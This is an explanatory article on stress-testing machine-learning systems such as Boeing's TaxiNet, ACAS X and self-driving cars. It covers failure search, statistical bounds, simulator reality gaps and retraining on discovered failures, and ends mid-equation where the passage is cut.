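# Using stress-test evidence in certification, retraining and runtime monitoring of machine-learning systems

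## What is a stress test of a machine-learning system, and what does it produce?

A stress test of a machine-learning system is a search for conditions under which the system fails. An ordinary test measures how well the system performs under typical conditions. Engineers use stress tests mostly on machines that move, such as aircraft and cars, and usually run them in simulation because many of the failures are collisions.

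The results have three main uses. Developers add the failures to the training data and retrain the model. They also use the results to build runtime monitors, components that watch the system during operation and raise an alarm when failure seems likely. Finally, they present the results as evidence for certification, a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a product meets the applicable requirements. Such evidence often forms part of an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

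### The parts of a stress test

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe such searches using a few common terms. The system under test acts in an environment, which is everything that it reacts to or that reacts to it. Disturbances are the features of the environment that the tester varies, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid, and a failure is any run that violates it. A counterexample is a specific set of conditions that produces a failure.

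Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, is an example. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The specification is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, which is Boeing's main requirement according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). The disturbances include clouds, rain and the time of day. A run in which the aircraft strays 1.6 m from the centreline is a failure.

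Other research groups have since adopted the task, sometimes under the same name but with different networks and requirements. A result for one of their systems may not hold for Boeing's. *SAVER* (2024) tests whether the aircraft is within 1 m of the centreline after taxiing 100 m. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated version in which the network only has to choose among five ranges of position and three of heading.

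Most such systems act over time, so a disturbance is usually a sequence, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), with one entry per time step. To judge which failures matter, the tester also needs a model *p*(*x*) of how likely each sequence is in real operation, built from recorded data or expert judgement. The methods mostly treat the system as a black box, meaning that the tester supplies conditions and observes what happens without using the network's internal weights. Formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists, uses the network's internals and has trouble scaling to large networks.

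### Why test accuracy says little about rare failures

Developers commonly judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. Rare failures hardly affect that figure. If a system fails in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 96% chance that 400 random runs will show no failure. The examples may also cover too narrow a range of conditions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the TaxiNet network learns from a finite set of images, while light, weather and camera imperfections vary widely in operation.

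A controller's average error over separate images also doesn't show whether its errors accumulate or get corrected. In a closed-loop test, each steering command changes what the camera records next. Ten small errors in the same direction can carry an aircraft off the centreline, while one large error may do no harm because the next command corrects it.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained their own small network for the taxiing task and ran 400 ordinary simulations under four cloud conditions, each from a random start up to 5 m off the centreline. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline, and at worst about 1 m. They then stress-tested the network by searching for small changes to its input images that would drive the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline.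 The search found a sequence of 26 altered images that did so, with no pixel changed by more than 2.8% of the full brightness range.

A verification tool computed those near-worst-case disturbances for each image, and the study scored their likelihood by size alone. Real puddles and skid marks will seldom form such harmful patterns. But the experiment still shows that the network had a weakness that 400 good runs had not revealed.

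### From random sampling to guided search

The simplest search draws conditions at random from *p*(*x*), simulates the system under them, checks the result against the specification, and repeats. This is enough for a system that fails often, but it wastes nearly every run on a mature system, because a pass alone doesn't show where to look next.

The hint comes from a robustness score, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the specification, negative when the run violates it, and close to zero when the run narrowly passes or fails. For TaxiNet's requirement, the score can be 1.5 minus the largest deviation in metres. A run that strays 1.4 m scores 0.1, and a run that strays 0.3 m scores 1.2. Both pass, but the tester now knows to try more conditions like those of the 1.4 m run. Finding a failure becomes a minimisation problem, in which the search tries to lower the score until it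 falls below zero.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a software toolkit with both passive and active samplers. The passive samplers spread trials over the space of conditions without regard to earlier results, while the active ones use earlier scores to choose new trials. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, draws a batch of conditions, selects the worst-scoring ones, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and draws again. Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far, then picks the next trial where the predicted score is low or very uncertain.

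In one demonstration, a simulated self-driving car had to change lanes around a disabled car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 m. The search could alter the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the self-driving car's cruising speed and reaction time. It found a scene with an orange car behind the cones in which the network failed to detect the cones, the lane change started too late and the two cars crashed. Because the search varied features such as colour and position rather than individual pixels, an engineer could guess the cause by looking at the scene.

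Guiding a search by a score can also go wrong. Corso and colleagues note that robustness may change abruptly from one set of conditions to the next. They also note that when a specification combines several quantities, the one with the largest numbers can outweigh the rest. A search that only moves towards lower scores may get stuck at a near miss while real failures lie elsewhere. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, which makes building them one step at a time attractive.

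### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure at all tends to return absurd ones. An oncoming car can always swerve across the line at the last moment, and no design could avoid the collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore ask for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t*, *T* the last step and *E* the set of failure states, the problem is:

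$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

The likelihood of a sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum without changing which sequence maximises it. The sum is convenient because the method uses reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that choose actions by trial and error to maximise the sum of their rewards.

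1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
2. At each time step the learning algorithm picks a disturbance and the simulator advances. The reward for the step is the log-probability of that disturbance, so an unlikely disturbance earns less than a likely one.
3. If the run ends in failure, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus. If it ends without one, the algorithm receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run stayed from failure.
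4. The algorithm updates its estimates of which disturbances pay off, and the simulator starts again. After a set number of runs, the output is the sequence with the highest total reward.

If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the search prioritizes reaching a failure and uses its remaining effort to find a likelier one. Likelihood is calculated over the whole sequence of disturbances, so a failure with fewer, larger disturbances can be likelier than one with many small ones. In the taxiing experiment by Julian and colleagues, a failure with 11 disturbances of size 0.040 had a total log-likelihood of −98, compared with about −126 for a failure with 26 disturbances of size 0.028.

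The first application was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing to replace TCAS. These systems track nearby aircraft and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical rate. Failure in this test meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

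Lee and colleagues simulated encounters between two aircraft, taking the starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data. The disturbances were the turns, climbs and accelerations the pilots would make if left to themselves. After a first instruction, each simulated pilot carried on for five seconds and then complied perfectly. The FAA had supplied ACAS X as compiled software that did not expose its internal state, so the search chose only the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. It could return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds.

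With 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, the search reached a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In a comparison at equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. The 18% is the success rate of the search and can't be used to estimate how often aircraft nearly collide. In almost six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

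Some failures were more useful than others. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the aircraft that was supposed to climb over the other began its climb from below it. In others, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues thought these sudden manoeuvres would be even rarer in reality than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive. The method depends mainly on *p*(*x*), because a "most likely" failure is only the most likely according to *p*(*x*).

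The search found a near-collision in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, and some of these exposed a fault in coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one climbing and the other descending. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, followed the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds faults that specialists take seriously.

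Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) apply the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their learning algorithm steers several vessels towards a ship whose collision-avoidance software is under test. The reward discourages abrupt changes of course so that the encounters stay plausible.

### The five products of a search

The most basic result of a stress test is a single counterexample, such as the scene with the orange car. Falsification is the search for a counterexample. It doesn't require a model of how likely different situations are, and an engineer can replay the counterexample as often as necessary to find out what went wrong.

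The most likely failure is the counterexample with the highest *p*(*x*), or the highest the search could find. It helps developers decide what to fix first, but it is only one event, and the system may have other, unrelated weaknesses.

A fuller picture comes from the failure distribution, the probability distribution over conditions given that they lead to failure:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ leads to failure}\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

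The indicator **1** equals 1 for conditions that lead to failure and 0 for all others, and *P*_fail is the overall probability of failure. Nobody can write this distribution down for a realistic system, but a program can learn to sample from it. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) does this by training a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into samples step by step. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, the model's samples matched the true failure distribution more closely than those of the baseline methods.

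*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the failures a similar model generates with those found by plain random simulation. The model reached a coverage score of 0.80, and the few failures it missed mostly involved odd sideways movements after a collision. Cross-entropy sampling produced too many failures of kinds that rarely occur in the true distribution, so a developer who retrained on its output would prepare the system for the wrong problems.

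A list of failure types is enough for many purposes. Lee and colleagues sorted their near-collisions by hand into groups such as badly timed altitude crossings and high turn rates. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* presents a method that automates part of this work by searching for a logical formula that describes, in general terms, disturbances that cause failure, rather than producing another example.

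An estimated failure probability answers a question that no collection of examples can: how often will this happen? Random sampling gives an estimate directly, as the fraction of runs that fail, but for rare failures it takes an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester draws conditions from another distribution *q*(*x*), under which failures are common, and corrects for the exaggeration by weighting each failure:

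$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ leads to failure}\}$$

If *q* makes a failure a hundred times too frequent, that failure counts for one hundredth. Corso and colleagues show that the best possible *q* is the failure distribution. Computing this distribution exactly would require the probability that the tester is trying to estimate, so practical methods approximate the distribution.

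One search can produce several of these products at once. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and fitted a statistical model to predict where the detector fails. They ran some new trials where that model was uncertain, some at the predicted border between success and failure, and some in the most likely failure regions. The search produced a set of failures, the most likely failure and an estimated failure probability, with far fewer simulations than random sampling needs.

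The same team reported that the method was supplementing FAA certification work on the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, the probability is that of missing a runway in a simulated image. How often a missed runway leads to an accident depends on the rest of the aircraft.

A search may also find no failure. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters with ACAS X, the search ended without a near-collision, and Lee and colleagues state that they could not tell whether no failure was reachable or the algorithm had missed it. An empty result can also leave little margin. In the taxiing experiment, the search found no failure with pixel changes of up to 0.027 but found one at 0.028. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failure.

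## What does a failure prove, and what does finding none prove?

The claim that a system never violates its specification covers its whole operating domain, meaning all the places, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers designed it for. One counterexample refutes the claim, but passing runs can't prove it, however many there are, because they cover only the conditions tested. A search for counterexamples therefore gives no formal proof of correctness, as Sitorus and colleagues note.

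A single run can refute only some kinds of requirement. Corso and colleagues point out that a concrete counterexample is enough when the requirement forbids something, such as straying more than 1.5 m from the centreline. If the requirement is that the aircraft eventually reach its gate, a recording that ends before the aircraft arrives is not a counterexample, because the aircraft might have arrived later. Adding a deadline solves this, because a recording can then show that the aircraft missed it.

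The counterexample also has to be valid. Its conditions must be within the system's operating domain, so a failure at night doesn't count against a system meant only for daytime use. If the failure was found in a simulator, the real system must also fail under the same conditions.

Even a valid counterexample doesn't show how often the system fails. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. To refute a claim such as "fewer than one failure in a million runs" with a single counterexample, a tester therefore also needs to know how common its conditions are. If a system fails under all conditions in a region that makes up 0.01% of runs, it fails at least once in 10,000 runs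 on average.

### The bound for a clean random test

Suppose a system fails with probability *θ* per run, and a tester makes *n* independent runs under conditions drawn at random from real operation. Each run passes with probability 1 − *θ*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *θ* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

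If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the results support an upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 runs. A bound of 1 in a million needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If one of *n* runs fails, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. The 95% is not the probability that the system meets the bound.

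Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.8 million runs without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. This bound is valid but far looser, because it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

Even the tighter bound requires a lot of testing when accidents are rare. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that showing an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving.

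The bound also applies per run, and a run may be short. If a trip is as long as 100 runs, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per run still allows a failure on almost one trip in ten.

Test runs can easily lose their independence. For example, 3,000 simulated taxi runs on one runway on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about other runways or rain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed. If this probability is 90%, failures come in clusters averaging ten. Clusters are then ten times rarer than failures, so establishing the same bound takes about ten times as many failure-free runs.

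### Why the bound does not apply to a directed search

A directed search picks its conditions based on earlier results, so its runs are neither independent nor drawn from real operation. The tester therefore can't use the number of runs as *n* in the bound.

A clean result from a directed search, which tries to make the system fail, is sometimes stronger evidence than the same number of clean random runs. Zhao and colleagues analyse this comparison using a failure region, the set of conditions under which a system fails. If a fraction *q* of real operation lies in the region, *t* random runs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If each directed run has a chance *d* of landing in it, *t* directed runs all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᵗ. The directed search is more likely to find a failure only if *d* is larger than *q*, and the tester doesn't know *d*.

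Suppose a car fails whenever it meets thick fog, which makes up 0.1% of its operation. A search finds a near miss in low sunlight and uses 10,000 runs to test variations of it, none of them in fog. It finds no failures, although the failure probability is 1 in 1,000. The tester would have had a 95% chance of meeting the fog with 3,000 random runs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither random testing nor spreading the runs evenly across situations is better in general. Suppose a tester divides driving into 100 kinds of situation and gives each the same number of runs. A kind that makes up 0.01% of driving gets 100 times as many runs as it would in a random test, while a kind that makes up 20% gets a twentieth as many. The even spread is therefore more likely to find failures that occur only in the rare kind, and less likely to find failures that occur only in the common one.

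### Correcting for the search with importance sampling

When a search finds failures, importance sampling can estimate how often the system fails in operation by weighting each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose a search makes 10,000 runs and puts 20% of them in a region that makes up 0.1% of operation. Half of these 2,000 runs fail, and all the runs elsewhere pass. The raw failure rate is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. But the search sampled the region 200 times as often as it occurs in operation, so each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The 1,000 failures therefore count as 5, and the estimated failure probability is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. This matches the direct calculation, in which the system is in the region 0.1% of the time and fails half the time there.

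Random sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to estimate the same probability equally precisely.

If the tester drew the 8,000 passing runs from normal operation outside the region, the 3/*n* bound still allows a failure probability of almost 0.04% there. That is nearly as large as the estimate, so a careful tester would report both figures.

The estimate depends on the operating distribution. If the region really makes up 1% of operation, the true failure probability is 0.5%, ten times the estimate. More runs can't reveal this error because it comes from the weight given to the region. Zhao and colleagues note that the distribution can also change after the test, for instance when new roads open or roadworks begin.

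The search must also have some chance of reaching every failure region. Corso and colleagues formally require that *q*(*x*), the distribution from which the search draws, be above zero wherever a failure is possible. A region that the search can never reach adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate comes out too low, and its calculated margin of error does not reflect the missing region.

The estimate is also unstable when the search visits a region much less often than real operation does. If it visits 100 times less often, a single failure there gets a weight of 100, so the estimate jumps when one is found. Corso and colleagues describe large weights as a warning sign. Remedies include capping the weights and combining the estimate with one from plain random sampling.

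Many searches have no known *q*(*x*). Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation keep changing where they search, so the tester can't simply attach weights to the failures they find. Testers usually use those failures to construct a suitable *q*(*x*) and then draw new runs from it.

### What a clean directed search can support

A directed search that finds no failures directly shows only that a certain method, with a certain budget, found nothing in the places it looked. How much engineers can infer about the system depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the system has a certain fault. If the search would have found the fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would have found the fault only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%.

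One way to judge a search that finds no failures is by its coverage. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the space of conditions that contains no test. If every test passes, the tester can rule out any failure region big enough to contain a ball of larger radius, but smaller or thinner regions can still lie between the tests. Dispersion is also hard to compute when there are many conditions to vary, and the number of tests needed grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six conditions takes a million runs.

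Coverage also treats all conditions alike, however often they occur. Zhao and colleagues stress that even with 100% coverage, the residual risk (the risk that remains after all testing and fixing) is unknown. The coverage figure depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as whether to divide speed into steps of 5 or 10 km/h.

The search budget is most informative when compared with the number of runs earlier searches needed to find failures. If the same search found failures in previous versions within 2,000 runs, a clean result after 50,000 is encouraging, but one after 500 means little. A tester can also repeat the search from other starting points or with other algorithms, which guards against one search getting stuck at a near miss. But any remaining failures may be harder to find, since developers have already fixed those that were easy to find.

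A more direct check is to plant faults in copies of the system, for example by making the detector miss pedestrians in dark clothing, and count how many the search finds. Even if it finds all of 20 planted faults, it might still miss up to 14% of faults of that kind, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound. The result applies to natural faults only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones, but engineers tend to plant faults they can already imagine.

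A directed search doesn't give a failure probability, whether or not it finds a failure. Estimating that probability still requires test runs sampled from a known distribution. A directed search that finds no failures is most useful as evidence that developers have looked for the failures they had reason to expect.

### Adding prior evidence with conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from experience with similar systems or evidence about how carefully its developers worked. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates that expresses what the engineers believed before the test, and updates it with each result. But nobody can justify a complete prior for the failure rate of a new car, and an optimistic prior can make a weak test look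 sufficient.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after the test.

Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is below *b* = 1/1,000, and that engineers already have confidence *c* that it is below a stricter value, *g* = 1/10,000. For a clean test, the worst prior puts all of *c* at exactly *g*, where a good system is most likely to fail. It puts the rest just above *b*, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the claim is true is at least:

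$$\frac{c\,(1-g)^n}{c\,(1-g)^n+(1-c)(1-b)^n}$$

The number of clean runs needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on *c*:

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |

The classical bound needs 3,000 runs, so a weak prior does not reduce the amount of testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that the method could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high. However, much of the final confidence then comes from the prior, so an assessor has to examine the evidence for the prior as closely as the test.

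The prior belief must also be about a stricter failure rate than the one to be demonstrated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 is also the rate to be demonstrated, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts all its weight right around that rate. Good and bad systems are then practically indistinguishable, so no number of failure-free runs raises the guaranteed confidence above 80%.

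When a test produces failures, the engineers must also state a lower limit on the failure rate, based for instance on mechanical breakdowns. Without this limit, the worst-case prior could give every good system a failure rate of exactly zero. A single failure would then rule out all of these systems and reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero.

Runs from a directed search that finds no failures can't count towards *n*, but they can be one reason for the prior confidence. There is no settled way to turn such reasons into a number, and Zhao and colleagues describe choosing suitable priors for autonomous vehicles as an open problem.

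*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a recent extension called confidence bootstrapping. This method estimates how likely the vehicles are to operate without failure over a limited period ahead, rather than requiring proof of lifetime safety at the start. A staged deployment keeps the risk small at first, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next.

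### Do failures in a simulator happen in reality?

These calculations give the failure rate only for the environment in which the runs took place. Three million clean runs in a simulator support a bound of 1 in a million for the simulated system. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it a false alarm when a simulated failure doesn't occur in reality, and false confidence when the simulator misses a real failure. A false alarm takes up engineering time, while false confidence can let a dangerous system onto the road.

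Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between failure rates estimated from simulated and real runs to chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the real runs, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first.

One proposal, illustrated with invented figures, is to check the simulator against a limited number of real runs. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after its developers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

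This check works for near misses because they are common. When failures are rare, 500 road runs will usually show none, so a simulator that never produces failures will seem to match the road perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models. Even when the failure rates match, the simulator and the road may produce quite different failures.

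Another approach is to replay individual simulated tests in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a California test track with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of the track and simulated one situation, the car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian hesitates halfway across the road. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

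Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe. They ran these 23 times with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures reappeared in 62.5% of the track runs, and one of those runs ended in a collision after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Of the 15 runs of safe and marginal cases, 14 (93.3%) stayed safe. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

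The study is good evidence that a simulator can point to real failures worth testing, but weaker evidence that the simulator's safe results hold on the track. One of the 15 runs was unsafe. Even if the runs had been independent, that would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 28%, and they were repeats of only five cases. The team also left out one group of simulated failures because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

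Some of the disagreement arose because a person at the track had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate this from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs using the measured timings. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, and the team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car by itself.

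Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a similar comparison indoors with a small model car. They tested a modular system, which detects obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and then plans a path, and an end-to-end system, which uses a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives on a real track while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

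| System and setting | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the same track, the simulator was too easy for one system and too hard for the other, so no single correction factor could have fixed its results. For the end-to-end system, it was too easy in one room and too hard in the other. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all its runs in both simulation and reality. Its real-world failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

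Mixed reality matched every failure count in the table, though the car didn't always leave its lane at the same point. The numbers are small, and driving a model car indoors is very different from driving in traffic. But the experiment suggests that real sensor data matter most when the failures come from perception. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, likewise judged a simulator by whether it suited a particular purpose. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing a camera system, because shadows and lighting are hard to reproduce.

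A cheaper safeguard is to repeat simulated failures in a better simulator, as *SimFusion* (2026) did for all the failures its simpler simulators produced. This removes some false alarms, but it can't reveal failures that the simpler simulator missed. The two simulators may also share a modelling error, in which case their agreement proves little.

There is still little direct evidence on how often simulated and real verdicts agree. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only eight reported pass/fail rates or disengagement rates (how often the automated system stops driving and a person takes over). The reviewers call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical tests that count false alarms and false confidence separately and distinguish routine situations from those close to the boundary between passing and failing.

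## Does retraining on discovered failures make a system safer?

Retraining on discovered failures usually makes a system better at similar situations, but it can make the system worse at others. In one experiment with Boeing's TaxiNet, adding training images from a stretch of runway where the network often failed made it less reliable overall, while adding the same number of ordinary images made it more reliable. The outcome depends on which failures developers add, how many they add, and whether they can supply the correct output for each one.

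### From a failure to training data

One counterexample teaches a network very little, because the network can memorise it without improving on similar cases. Developers therefore turn a set of failures into a larger set of training examples:

1. Group the failures by the conditions they share.
2. Find the cause of each group.
3. Generate new examples with the same cause.
4. Give each example a label, the correct answer that the network should have produced.
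5. Mix the new examples with ordinary training data.
6. Retrain the network.
7. Search for failures again, since the new network may have different weaknesses.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, automated much of this work for a network that detects cars in road images. Their program pasted pictures of cars onto road scenes, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. For each picture, it chose 14 settings, including the number of cars, their positions and the brightness, then ran the detector and compared the detections with the cars in the picture. If the detector found fewer than 75% of the cars, or fewer than 75% of its detections were cars, the program added the picture to the new training set. Labelling took no extra work, because the program itself had placed the cars.

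The program also added each failure to an error table, with columns for features such as car model, background and brightness. For features with a natural order, such as brightness, it used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. Brightness probably matters if the failures bunch together at one level rather than occurring at every level. For features without an order, such as car model, the program looked for combinations that often occur in the table. An engineer might learn that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads, and the program can then generate more pictures of that kind.

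A table of failures alone can mislead. If 60% of the failures occur on forest roads but 60% of all the pictures also show forests, forests may be irrelevant to the failures. An engineer has to compare how often the network fails with and without a suspected feature, and then test directly whether that feature causes the failures.

### The TaxiNet retraining study

Fremont and colleagues went through the whole procedure once with TaxiNet. Boeing did not tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they didn't know where the gaps in the training data were. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds at random times of day, in random weather and from random starting points along 2 km of runway. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, so the requirement gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and required it to stay there afterwards. The testers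 used only starting positions from which this was possible. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

The team recorded every run and plotted the results against each condition. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m down it, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. On clear afternoons, TaxiNet's performance varied erratically with the time of day.

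Dim light and missing markings explained the first two groups, but the afternoon failures were surprising because the images were bright and clear. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, though clouds make it fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the failures, they simulated clear days from a fixed position, varying only the time. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, the erratic results disappeared.

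When the controller received the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, every run that had failed now passed, so the team retrained only the network. They trained each new version on the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions from the whole test range | 82% | 3.9% |
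| Conditions spread evenly over the test range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from broader data. The team could have achieved this gain without analysing any failures, because the program that generated the random conditions existed before the search began. Broader data also removed the failures linked to time of day and clouds. However, the new images covered the same range of conditions as the test, which Boeing's images may not have done. The jump from 55% to 82% therefore shows the value of training data that match the operating domain, but provides little evidence about the value of retraining on discovered failures.

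The runway crossing remained a problem, so the team changed the mix of training images. Half now came from the 400 m around the crossing, up from 20%. Another 35% came from the first 400 m of the runway, where the network also performed poorly. The remaining 1,200 m supplied 15%, down from 60%.

The resulting network rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway it did worse than both networks trained on broad data. Fremont and colleagues suggest a larger training set might help. They also point out that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

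The losses elsewhere follow from how training works. A network learns by reducing its average error over the training set. If *r*ₖ is the share of training images from condition *k*, and *L*ₖ is the average error on them, training minimises:

$$\sum_k r_k L_k$$

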